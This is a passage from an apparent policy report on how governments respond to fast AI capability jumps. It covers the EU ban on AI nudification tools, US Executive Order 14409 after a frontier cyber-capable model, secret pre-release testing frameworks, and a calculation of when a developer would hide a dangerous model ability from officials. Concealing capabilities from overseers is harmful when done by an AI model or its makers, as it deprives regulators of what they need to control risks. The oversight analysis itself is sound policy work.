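- **26 March:** Parliament adopts its own.
- **7 May:** the two reach a provisional deal.
- **16 June:** Parliament passes the final text.
- **29 June:** the Council adopts it.
- **27 July:** the regulation enters into force.
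- **2 December:** the ban applies.

The deal came after nine hours of talks in the third round of negotiations, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament reach agreement to simplify AI rules*. Legislators could move quickly because they already had a bill in progress and a narrow target that few people would defend. Companies then had just over four months after the regulation entered into force before the ban applied.

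Other parts of the same regulation instead postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or border control, to December 2027, and for AI built into products such as lifts to August 2028. In the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the legislators blamed delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities, which suggests that adopting a law is not always the slowest step.

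Some countries acted against Grok within days. Indonesia blocked it on 10 January 2026, and Malaysia did so the next day. Both had restored access by early February, after X promised stronger safeguards. The EU ban began to apply almost 11 months after Indonesia's block, but it covers every AI system on the EU market and has no end date. It also leaves lawful uses alone, whereas the blocks stopped people from using Grok even for harmless purposes.

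The comparison does not show that either approach was better. A block can limit harm while legislators write a law, and the law can cover the apps that people turn to when one chatbot is unavailable. The promises Indonesia and Malaysia got from one company would have done little about the many smaller services built for this purpose.

The EU's 264 days also understate how slow the procedure is, because they measure its response to a scandal rather than to a capability. Entrevue dates the spread of these "nudification" tools to 2017, nine years before the ban. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped write the ban, said the Commission had lacked the tools to deal with the problem and perhaps also the determination.

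### What the EU ban requires

The ban prohibits companies from selling an AI system that is intended to make the prohibited material, or one that foreseeably and reproducibly makes it and lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. It also prohibits anyone from using an AI system to make such material. It does not stop developers from giving a system the technical ability to make intimate images.

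This gives capability tests a direct role in enforcement. A tester who can repeatedly get prohibited material from a system has evidence for half of the second condition. The authorities then have to judge the other half, the system's safeguards. The legislators also protected legitimate tests of whether systems comply with the ban on child sexual abuse material, since testers could otherwise break the law by running them.

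The regulation bases the required safeguards on the state of the art rather than a fixed list for every company, so the requirement should become stricter as methods improve, without another amendment. This also creates uncertainty. When the ban took effect, the Commission's guidelines on how to apply it were still a draft, with comments open until 8 January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Companies already faced fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, with the applicable maximum depending on the company.

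On the first day, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep nudification apps off their services. This was sensible because the EU can enforce its rules against the large app stores, while an app's maker may be outside the EU and hard to punish. Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, expects the ban to make such material harder to create and to push large companies to improve their safeguards, but it is too early to know whether he is right.

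### Rules that become outdated more slowly

Legislators can let an agency update the thresholds in a law. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, and the European Commission can change this figure by delegated act. An update could therefore take months instead of the years needed to pass a new law.

Giving an agency the power to update a threshold does not ensure that the agency will set it well. Companies will press for a higher figure, and an agency short of experts may leave the old one in place. The computing power used to train a model is also an imperfect sign of what the model can do. If developers learn to reach the same ability with a tenth of the computing power, a dangerous model can fall below the threshold. A threshold based on test results would avoid this problem, but developers would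 find it harder to predict before training whether a model will cross it.

Scheduled reviews are a weaker tool, but legislators accept them more easily because reviews leave them in control of the text. The AI Act requires the Commission to review the list of banned practices every year. California's SB 53 requires the state's technology department to recommend changes to the law's main definitions each year, starting in 2027, but only the legislature can make them. At the 2026 pace, one developer would release about seven models between annual reviews. A review also achieves little if nobody has gathered new evidence, as when BIS renewed its control on satellite-image software without showing that the control had worked. Legislators could require each review to include repeated tests and allow an unscheduled review after a serious capability report.

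An if-then commitment specifies the response to a capability before anyone finds it. Karnofsky (2024) describes the general form in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*. If a model has a certain ability, certain protections must be in place, and the developer will delay the model if they are not. A government could write such a commitment into law, for example by requiring tighter access controls within seven days if a model completes a specified attack on a simulated power station in at least three of ten attempts.

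Such a rule is only as reliable as its test. A model that succeeds 30% of the time on average would trigger this one in about 62% of ten-attempt tests, and a model that succeeds 10% of the time would trigger it in about 7%. If the developer could run the test three times and submit only the lowest score, the more capable model would avoid triggering the rule about 76% of the time. To prevent this, the law would have to count every attempt or have a government tester run them.

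The other weaknesses are harder to fix. Nobody can write an "if" for a danger nobody has imagined, and the "then" may require a safeguard that does not exist yet.

Competition can also weaken voluntary commitments. CSET points out that companies may feel pressure to release models that cross their own risk thresholds because they expect rivals to release similar ones. A law can apply the same condition to all domestic rivals, but not to a foreign developer that publishes its model weights.

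These designs can support each other. An if-then rule gives the quickest response, an agency can update the test when it becomes too easy, and a scheduled review can assess whether the protections worked. All three still require a legislature to pass the original law first.

### How much evidence should come first

Researchers disagree about how much legislators should know before they act. Bommasani and colleagues (2025) argue in *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* that scientific evidence should guide policy and that policy should help produce evidence faster. They favour testing before release, monitoring harm afterwards, more disclosure of companies' safety practices and legal protection for outside researchers. On this view, a rule based on speculation may target the wrong danger and impose costs on everyone who has to comply.

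In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) agree that evidence is valuable, but argue that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. New dangers have no record of past harm, and companies hold much of the relevant data. The researchers point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies called for more evidence to delay regulation. They propose 15 goals for rules that would help governments find and study risks.

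The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls the problem an "evidence dilemma". If governments act early, their measures may prove useless or unnecessary. If they wait for stronger evidence, a sudden jump in AI capabilities may catch them unprepared, or they may act too late to limit the harm. The report mentions two partial solutions. Governments could adopt measures that take effect when new evidence of a risk appears, or require developers to show that a model is safe before release.

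The two camps agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Both want companies to disclose more and outside researchers to have better protection, and neither measure requires proof that a model is dangerous. They disagree mainly about whether to restrict models before anyone has been harmed. That disagreement depends on whether good evidence will arrive in time and whether a needless rule would do more damage than a late one.

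Recent EU experience partly supports both sides. Nudification tools hurt people for years while the evidence accumulated, which supports Casper's group. But legislators set duties for high-risk systems before the necessary standards existed and then had to postpone those duties, as Bommasani's group might have warned.

A sensible standard of evidence would be higher for more burdensome rules and lower when the harm would be irreversible. A duty to test and report costs developers relatively little, so legislators could base one on evidence as limited as the GAO's. A licensing system for all frontier models could keep useful products off the market for months, so legislators should first require evidence of a trend across several developers and a comparison with what people can do without AI. Governments should prepare for biological attacks without waiting for either kind of evidence, since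 the defences take years to build and also help against natural outbreaks.

One risk of this approach is that legislators could pass a testing law, collect results every year and treat the need for more evidence as a permanent reason to do nothing else. They could guard against this by stating in the law which results would lead to a vote on stronger measures and the deadline for that vote.

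## From Mythos Preview to Executive Order 14409

The president signed an executive order 56 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. By comparison, the EU took 264 days to ban AI-generated intimate imagery, which was fast for legislation. A president can act this quickly because an executive order needs no vote or public consultation. A later president can revoke it just as quickly. President Trump cancelled President Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

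| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since previous event | Days since announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | – | 0 |
| 5 May | POLITICO reports on a draft order | 28 | 28 |
| 6 May | An official proposes drug-style approval, and the White House retreats | 1 | 29 |
| 21 May | Trump cancels the signing of a later draft | 15 | 44 |
| 2 June | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 | 12 | 56 |
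| 2 July | Deadline for the 30-day tasks | 30 | 86 |
| 1 August | Deadline for the 60-day tasks, including the testing framework | 30 | 116 |

Zhipu released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, in the same month as the last deadline, at about the time the government finished designing its process. GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview in one test of building exploits.

### Drug-style approval, proposed and withdrawn

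The administration was on bad terms with Anthropic, the company that had made the discovery. In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had labelled the company a supply chain risk because it would not let the military use its Claude models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to *A New AI Model Just Changed the Cybersecurity Game. Washington Wasn't Ready* (Bailey, 2026). Tom's Hardware reported that the label barred defence contractors from using Anthropic's technology and that the company sued. By May, federal agencies were reportedly asking for Mythos Preview, and officials were quietly setting up a board to reconsider the label.

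Bailey calls the result a self-inflicted blind spot, which is only partly fair because Anthropic still had a testing agreement with CAISI. But the dispute made it harder for the company to brief the defence officials who would have to respond to an attack.

An early draft of the order would have made government review compulsory, according to Tom's Hardware. The 16-page draft that POLITICO described on 5 May covered cybersecurity, open-weight models, federal contracts and a system for reviewing the most capable models before release. The next day, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested that developers should release such models only after proving them safe, "Just like an FDA drug", referring to the US agency that approves medicines. By evening, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles had responded that the government was "not in the business of picking winners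 and losers".

Bailey objected that the FDA deals with stable products, whereas AI systems can behave differently in use than in testing. A more immediate problem was that no existing test could prove a model safe, so an approval system would have had to either accept weaker evidence than Hassett implied or block most frontier models.

Trump cancelled the signing of a later draft on 21 May, a few hours before it was due. He said he did not want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The lobbying firm BGR cites reports that his adviser David Sacks had raised concerns. Twelve days later, Trump privately signed a very similar text, in which BGR found only two notable differences. The government would get up to 30 days with a model instead of 90, and agencies would have to consult the Commerce Secretary rather than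 only the head of NIST, which is part of his department.

### Why the access period fell from 90 days to 30

The 30-day period was a compromise between officials worried about national security and officials opposed to regulation, according to Mondaq. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days.

The companies' release schedules help explain their concern. If each review took the full 90 days, a developer releasing a frontier model every 49 days would have nearly two under review on average. If reviews took 30 days, it would usually finish one before the next began.

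Officials can test a model while the developer completes its own checks, so early access delays a release only if the model would otherwise have been ready sooner. Thirty days should be enough for testers who have their tasks ready, since a check might take about a week.

The government's 30-day access period is much too short for repairs, which could take 90 days or more. This is less serious than it sounds because the period ends when the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", not to the public, a detail many press accounts leave out. Those partners would include the companies that write the patches, so most repairs would happen after the 30 days. The order sets no minimum time between the release to partners and the public release. In Anthropic's case, partners got Mythos Preview 63 days before the public got Fable 5. For defenders, the length of that gap probably matters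 more than whether the government's access period is 90 days or 30.

### What the order requires

The text in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) gives agencies five tasks to complete within 30 days:

- The Committee on National Security Systems must prioritise the defence of the government's most sensitive computer systems.
- The Defense Department must do the same for military systems.
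- CISA must issue binding directives and other guidance to protect civilian agencies, expand AI-based defensive tools, and help states and operators of critical infrastructure get access to them.
- The Treasury must set up a clearinghouse for software flaws with the NSA (the National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence) and CISA.
- The White House budget office must look for existing grant money to support AI tools that detect flaws.

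The clearinghouse would coordinate the search for flaws so that several teams do not scan the same software. It would also confirm findings, decide which repairs come first and help distribute patches. This is a sensible response to Project Glasswing, where maintainers had far more reports than they could handle. But companies take part voluntarily, and the order provides no new money for writing the patches.

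CISA had until 2 July to help hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain tools including, where appropriate, covered frontier models. But officials had until 1 August to decide which models were covered.

The 60-day tasks include a hiring programme for cybersecurity specialists, the classified benchmark and the voluntary framework. The NSA's director decides which models pass the threshold, after consulting other officials. A developer that joins the framework can ask whether its model qualifies, give the government early access, and work with officials to choose the trusted partners. The order also directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, but sets no deadline for this.

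### Section 3(c) and the letter to Anthropic

Ten days after signing the order, the administration forced Anthropic to stop foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This seems to conflict with section 3(c), which the National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* describes as "an explicit prohibition" on compulsory licensing.

Section 3 provides only that nothing "in this section" authorises a compulsory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. It therefore stops officials from basing such a requirement on section 3, but not from basing one on another law. Section 5(a) preserves agencies' existing powers, and section 5(c) prevents companies from suing to enforce the order. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter relied on export law, so it did not break the order, whatever its other legal weaknesses.

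The letter undermined the order's promise of voluntary cooperation. Anthropic had let the government test its safeguards before release and still lost its models three days later. A rival could conclude that cooperation offers little protection, or that refusing would be even riskier. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the government worked closely with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 on 9 July. On 21 July, Google said it had also given the government early access to a cyber model. Companies were still cooperating after June, but it is unclear whether they did so willingly.

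The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that Congress consider how the suspension affects compliance with the order. Officials could limit any harm to compliance by promising not to restrict a model after a completed review unless they have new evidence. Under such a promise, they would have had to explain in June what the Amazon report added to the tests already done.

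### What agencies delivered

The evidence of delivery is clearest for CISA's directive and the voluntary framework. "Unclear" in this table does not mean an agency missed its deadline.

| Task | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Defend national security and military systems | 2 July | Unclear |
| Directives and tools from CISA | 2 July | Directive issued on 10 June; wider access to tools unclear |
| Clearinghouse | 2 July | Unclear; the Treasury had not specifically requested 2027 funding for it |
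| Search for grant money | 2 July | Unclear |
| Classified benchmark and threshold | 1 August | Unclear |
| Voluntary framework | 1 August | Complete on time, according to the White House, but unpublished |
| Hiring programme | 1 August | Unclear |
| Prosecutions | No deadline | Justice Department task force on AI announced on 5 November |

CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04 eight days after Trump signed the order, so its staff had probably started work on it before the signing. The directive updates CISA's rules on fixing flaws, including its 2021 directive on flaws that attackers are known to exploit. It sorts flaws by four criteria: whether the affected system is exposed, whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and whether the attack gives them full control. If all four apply, agencies have three days to fix the flaw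 (Smith, 2026, *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*). Agencies can defer fixing less dangerous flaws.

Three days is a large improvement on the two weeks agencies normally had under the 2021 directive. But the three-day deadline does not cover a flaw that only an AI model has found. Agencies also had 180 days to start meeting the new deadlines. That period ended on 7 December, eight months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

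### The unpublished framework

Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from unnamed people who attended White House meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 4 August, reported these terms:

- The framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition.
- It excludes open models, and nothing in it restricts them after release.
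- During a review, the model stays in a high-security environment, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who uses it.
- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to their final form as possible. This should keep testers from assessing a weaker early version, which UK AISI did in April. But officials then learn about a dangerous ability later, perhaps months after the developer's own staff began using the model.

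The vague definition is surprising because the order called for a measured threshold. In September, a source told Axios that the definition amounted to telling developers they would know when they were making a new frontier model. The NSA may have set a threshold and withheld it from the companies at the meeting, or the threshold may not have been ready. In either case, a developer that cannot see the threshold does not know whether its model is covered.

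Excluding open models leaves a larger gap. Joseph Hoefer of the advocacy firm Monument Advocacy said the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for advanced Chinese open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). He is right that a voluntary US process cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing a model, but the government could still test the model after release and warn defenders, as CAISI did with GLM-5.3. The NSA may also want a broader role. In August, a senior NSA official said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026).

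The best-known model reviewed since August is GPT-6 Astra, the first to reach the highest level of cyber risk on OpenAI's own scale. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had submitted it to the government and called the process "productive". OpenAI released Astra in early September, which left just enough time for a full 30-day review under the finished framework. But neither OpenAI nor the government has to publish the dates, the results or any changes that officials requested. The public can tell from Altman's comment that a review took place, but not whether it made Astra any safer.

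### The case for secrecy and the case against

The order requires the benchmark, but not the framework, to be classified. A White House official told reporters that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

A columnist at Semafor gave a better reason. He argued that private companies know much more about AI safety than the government does, and that nobody can yet certify a model as safe. He thinks the reviews are mainly useful for giving the government a head start in cyber attack and defence, which it would want to keep private. This is a good argument for hiding test results and methods, but it also means that a completed review should give the public little reassurance, because its main purpose may not be to protect them.

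Critics argued that people outside government need to know the rules. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, asked the White House to publish the framework. Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wanted AI oversight handled by a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned", according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026).

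Secrecy also causes practical problems for developers. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out that a company that officials have not briefed must decide whether to join without knowing the terms. Even the companies at the August meeting could not copy or photograph the final text, so they were essentially relying on memory, according to Axios' *Scoop* (September 2026). It is hard to see how this improves security, since engineers who must follow rules on storage, access and logging are more likely to make mistakes if they cannot read them.

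A memo in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* focuses on how officials make decisions. The NSA helps design the benchmark and also decides which models pass the threshold, so no outsider can catch its mistakes. Developers cannot tell whether the agency treats them all alike, which gives them less reason to volunteer. The memo proposes that federally funded research centres run the tests, with the NSA keeping the final decision. These centres already do classified work and do not depend on AI developers for money. The memo suggests budgeting $30 million to $75 million for the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that. Adding another organisation could take up part of a 30-day review, so the centres would need their test systems ready before a model arrived.

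The memo also calls for public criteria for choosing trusted partners. CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, an industry partnership that began in 2021, never published clear criteria for membership. Its first members were mostly large technology and security companies, and CISA's own advisers later asked for a more transparent process. The same could happen with early access to AI models. Wiles had said the government would not pick winners, but the order gives officials a role in choosing who gets a powerful model first.

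The White House could publish the review procedure, the criteria for partners, and the name and review dates of each model, all without revealing anything about the tests. That would meet most of the critics' objections.

### How other governments reacted

The United Kingdom's most useful early response was UK AISI's testing, which gave defenders independent evidence about Mythos Preview. On 22 June, 76 days after the announcement, the British cybersecurity agency issued a joint warning with its counterparts in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The agencies wrote in NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) that they must "act swiftly to remain ahead". CyberScoop's *Five Eyes alliance say advanced AI hacking models months away* reported that the agencies expected advanced hacking abilities to become widely available within the year, despite companies'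 efforts to restrict them.

Senior officials from the NSA and CISA signed this statement while the US government was still blocking access to Fable 5. The two positions are compatible if a restriction is only meant to gain time. But a restriction with no end date is harder to defend, because the signatories did not expect control over access to last.

The EU's AI Act already required Anthropic to reduce systemic risks from its models, but the Commission could not enforce this requirement until 2 August, 117 days after the announcement. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* adds that neither the Act nor its guidance specifies how much a company must reduce a cyber risk. In April, the EU therefore depended on Anthropic's decision to limit access. Reports soon emerged that unauthorised users had reached the model despite these limits.

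European governments also did not know whether they would benefit from the American framework. It was unclear in August whether foreign governments could be trusted partners. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the EU declined to comment and the UK did not respond.

The US Treasury received the most direct role of any financial authority. The order puts it in charge of the clearinghouse, even though CISA has more experience coordinating repairs. This could help banks get warnings from a department they already know, but it may be less useful to hospitals and water companies, which have little reason to deal with the Treasury.

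Organisations without access to Mythos Preview could still prepare in ways that require no AI model. The Five Eyes agencies urged leaders not to treat cyber risk "as a purely technical issue", according to Inside Privacy's *Five Eyes Cybersecurity Agencies Issue Statement Regarding AI-Related Shifts in Cybersecurity Risks*. A hospital manager can act on this by deciding in advance who may shut down a system for an urgent patch. Small organisations can also use CISA's four criteria to sort their own repairs, although the directive binds only federal agencies.

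Defenders need better tools as well as this kind of preparation. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* argues that AI will strengthen defence only if governments, companies and non-profits deliberately spread access to it. The order reflects this for rural hospitals and community banks, but these institutions also need staff who can install the fixes.

### Changes since the August framework

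On 29 September, six companies signed a separate White House accord. They agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor and appoint an independent board committee to review the audits. The accord is broader than the order because it covers biological and chemical dangers as well as cyber ones. But it has no penalties, no detailed technical standards for the auditors and no federal agency in charge of compliance, according to *Trump's AI Accord* (Mondaq).

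Unlike the framework, the accord is public. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* notes that this might allow the Federal Trade Commission to punish companies that break their promises. Cato also criticises the accord for not specifying when, how and on what grounds the government can intervene. Companies had faced the same uncertainty since the letter to Anthropic.

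At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also committed to having minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 and aimed to hold their first board reviews by then. Outsiders can check whether the companies meet these dates, although a company could meet all of them with a weak audit.

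The day before that meeting, the government made new findings about AI capabilities public. AI developers had recently told officials about discoveries that weaken some of the cryptography now used to protect communications and payments. The Office of the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA assessed the discoveries with the companies and found no "immediate and widespread threat", according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*. The agencies still called for faster upgrades because they expected criminals and hostile states to gain similar abilities.

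This was more open than the government's handling of the framework. Officials disclosed that the ability existed and said how urgent they thought it was, but withheld details that could help an attacker. They could also build on a separate order Trump had signed in June to speed up the move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. But the agencies did not name the affected systems or set deadlines for replacing them, so a bank reading the statement would know to upgrade its encryption sooner, but not which systems to upgrade first.

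## Dividing staff, authority and information between fast and slow work

Agencies were still carrying out Executive Order 14409 when AI developers told officials about the weaknesses in cryptography. New reports will keep arriving before the government has finished acting on old ones, so officials have to decide in advance which staff, powers and information to assign to emergencies and which to lasting policy. Five of these choices matter most.

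| Choice | Options | Sign that it has gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | One team for both jobs, separate teams, or a core team with outside reserves | Work on standards stops whenever a report arrives |
| Authority | One lead body or several; executive discretion or a process set by statute | Companies get conflicting instructions, or cannot find out who can lift an order |
| Information | Secrecy, full publication, or release in stages | Officials cannot name anything an attacker would still learn from publication |
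| Trust | Enforcers receive the reports, or a separate body does | Government testers keep finding abilities that developers knew about and did not report |
| Attention | A body for one kind of danger, or a common core with specialist teams | Nobody can say who would handle a different kind of report |

### Staff

The people who can test a dangerous model are usually the same people who can write a good standard for testing it. A small agency has little time between emergencies for standards work. Suppose four developers each release a frontier model every 49 days, the pace of early 2026, and each gives the government 30 days of access. On average, officials would have 2.4 models under review at once. Even a one-week check of each model would take 28 days out of every 49, not counting work on unexpected reports.

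The US testing body has few people to divide. CAISI, which the administration recently renamed CAISSI, has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). The coordinator that Kraprayoon and colleagues proposed would alone cost $8 million. CISA has more staff but lost about a third of them in the year before June 2026, according to Horizon's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?*

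Splitting the experts into two permanent teams would protect the slow work, but people who never run tests tend to write standards that testers cannot apply. Staff could instead swap teams every six months or so. The agency could also limit how many people the emergency team may borrow and for how long, for example to a third of the standards team for two weeks. Having someone outside the emergency team approve any exception matters more than the exact limit.

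The government could bring in outside experts for the largest emergencies. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a 2025 report from the legal think tank LawAI, argues that the government cannot afford to keep hundreds of specialists at private-sector salaries, and that most of the relevant experts work elsewhere. But even expedited hiring routinely takes three to six months, so an expert whose hiring began on the first day of a 90-day restriction would, at best, arrive as it ended. A Secret clearance typically adds several months unless the agency processes it in parallel with hiring, and a Top Secret clearance with access to the most sensitive intelligence can take from six months to over a year.

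The existing hiring routes also exclude many of the people the government would want. One lets agencies share an expert's salary costs with the employer but excludes for-profit companies, including the frontier developers. Another lets agencies appoint private-sector consultants, who cannot do work that regular employees already do. A third has neither limit, but the government cannot split the cost with an employer. Many experts in the United States are not citizens and cannot get the necessary clearances, and experts at AI companies often own shares that create a conflict of interest.

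LawAI recommends six remedies:

- listing the AI security experts agencies already have;
- creating a national reserve of cleared experts who train together;
- keeping contractors on retainer for immediate work;
- creating a hiring route for experts from private companies;
- speeding up clearances;
- giving agencies recruiters who can judge technical skill.

The reserve would help most, because the slow steps would be finished before an emergency began. In June 2026, a presidential memorandum directed the Office of Personnel Management to create something similar, an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve". Its value will depend on how many members already have clearances and an employer's agreement to release them, since a company facing the same emergency will want to keep its best people.

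The conflicts of interest are easier to manage if the reserve divides the work. Experts from non-profits and federally funded research centres could judge whether a model is dangerous, while company engineers help repair the affected systems. An engineer with shares in one developer should not help decide whether to suspend a rival's model.

### Authority

According to Horizon, the June order and memorandum spread responsibility for AI security across many offices, from the Treasury to the NSA. Neither document gave BIS a task, but ten days after the order, officials took the strongest action of the year using export controls, which BIS runs.

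Involving several agencies helps because they know different industries. CISA knows who runs the power stations, and a health agency knows who makes vaccines. If one agency misjudges a report, another may also catch the mistake. But a company negotiating over a suspended model needs to know whose agreement will lift the suspension. A coordinator that sorts reports and leaves the response to specialist agencies gives companies a single contact, but somebody still has to settle disagreements between the agencies.

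*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommends making CAISI the lead agency for AI risks. The White House's science office and the National Security Council would jointly run a group to coordinate the other agencies. Later events at CAISI have shown that this arrangement could be fragile. In April 2026, the centre got a new director who lost the job within days, and the next one resigned after a few months. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI officials have recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House will alter or mute the centre's findings, while others hope that being closer to the president will bring it more money.

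Both could happen. The safest arrangement is for testers to put their findings on record before political leaders decide what to do, and for a named official to sign any restriction. Leaders could still overrule the testers, but legislators could see that they had. Nobody outside government can tell whether this happened in June.

President Trump added another body, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October. According to *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026), it has to reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions". Representative Lori Trahan objected that the initiative had no durable strategy backed by Congress (Hindustan Times, *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*). The president can end a task force as quickly as he created it, as he can with an executive order, and he can fill it with people who agree with him.

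Congress could pass a statute specifying who may restrict a model in an emergency, what evidence they need, how long the restriction lasts and who reviews it, while leaving the decision in each case to officials. Officials could still act quickly, and the rules would remain in place when the people in charge change.

The November elections improved the prospects for such a law, but not enough to make it likely. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, podcast host Wiblin puts the Democrats' new majorities at 56 senators and at least 250 representatives. If all of them voted for a bill, it would still need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin sees signs that whistleblower protection and mandatory incident reporting to Congress might get that much support.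 These measures would give legislators better information but wouldn't settle who can suspend a model.

### Information

Officials can reduce the conflict between protecting lead time and informing legislators by releasing information in stages. They can delay publication until the information is less useful to attackers, then release the same version to everyone, or they can use tiered publication, which gives different groups different amounts of detail from the start.

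The convention for disclosing software flaws already combines the two. The following schedule, with suggested dates, applies the same idea to a dangerous cyber ability in a closed model.

| Who receives it | What they receive | When |
|---|---|---|
| Government testers and makers of affected software | The test method and full results | The same day |
| Members of Congress on the relevant committees, and their cleared staff | The evidence, the action taken and its legal basis | Within 48 hours |
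| Rival developers | A test to run on their own models | As soon as they can run it securely |
| The public | What the model can do, roughly how well, and what any restriction costs | Day 30, unless publication would expose systems nobody has protected |
| The public | The test design and the reasons for each decision | Once most systems have patches, or after a year |

The public stages matter even if Congress gets everything in private. Secret briefings allow Congress to supervise an emergency, but they are a poor basis for winning support for a law, because legislators cannot repeat classified evidence in a debate or show it to a company that disputes the need for the law.

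The deadline for the final stage also requires officials to explain each year why the information is still dangerous. Without it, outsiders would have to argue for releasing a document they have never read. Officials should be able to keep a working attack method secret for longer, but a different official should approve the extension.

The public version could become too vague to be useful. An article in Independent Australia proposes standard public summaries of AI incidents, with fuller confidential reports for regulators. It says the public should learn what went wrong, who noticed, who acted and whether the fix worked. A public summary of a capability report could answer similar questions. It should also include the number of attempts and the success rate, which rarely help an attacker. UK AISI published these figures for Mythos Preview in April without publishing a way to repeat the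 attacks.

The US government, by contrast, has withheld its testing framework and published less of its own testers' work. By August, members of Congress were asking why CAISI had stopped releasing its safety reports, according to the Associated Press, though its ranking of GLM-5.3 became public in September.

### Trust, and what aviation can teach

A developer that reports a dangerous ability may lose the right to sell the model. Consider a company that cares only about money. It will report if

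**q × F > r × L**

where *q* is the chance that officials would find out anyway, *F* is the penalty for hiding the ability, *r* is the chance that a report leads to a shutdown and *L* is the cost of that shutdown.

Suppose a shutdown would last 18 days and cost the company $10 million a day, and a report has a 10% chance of causing one. The expected cost of reporting is then $18 million. Under the House bill, hiding the ability for 100 days could bring a penalty of about $200 million, but with only a 5% chance of discovery, the expected penalty is $10 million, so the company stays silent. If government testing raises the chance of discovery to 20%, the expected penalty becomes $40 million and the company reports. Officials could also get the company to report by promising that no shutdown will last more than seven days without independent confirmation. This would cut the expected cost of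 reporting to about $7 million if the testers did not confirm the finding.

The figures in this example are invented, and companies also care about their reputations and about preventing harm. But the example shows that officials can encourage reporting by testing more or by making their response more predictable. Larger fines alone do little if nobody is likely to discover that a company failed to report.

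Aviation dealt with a similar problem by separating safety reports from punishment. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots had good reason to be wary of confessing mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over the programme in 1976. NASA removes identifying details from the reports before sharing them. FAA rules bar the agency from using the reports in enforcement, except for accidents and crimes. When the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it generally waives the penalty if the mistake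 was unintentional, the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days, and the pilot had no recent violations.

The programme receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, so people clearly trust it enough to use it. It is much harder to show that the programme prevents crashes, because aircraft, training and warning systems also improved over the same decades that flying became far safer.

Denmark offers better evidence on the narrower question of whether protecting people who report mistakes leads to more reports. Until 2001, Danish air traffic controllers could face punishment and press attention for mistakes they reported. Parliament then made the reports confidential and protected controllers who filed them, while keeping a penalty for failing to report. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900, according to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by an international aviation safety group.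 Some of the increase may have come from controllers reporting a wider range of events, but the increase is so large that this probably does not explain all of it.

AI developers differ from pilots in several ways that weaken the comparison:

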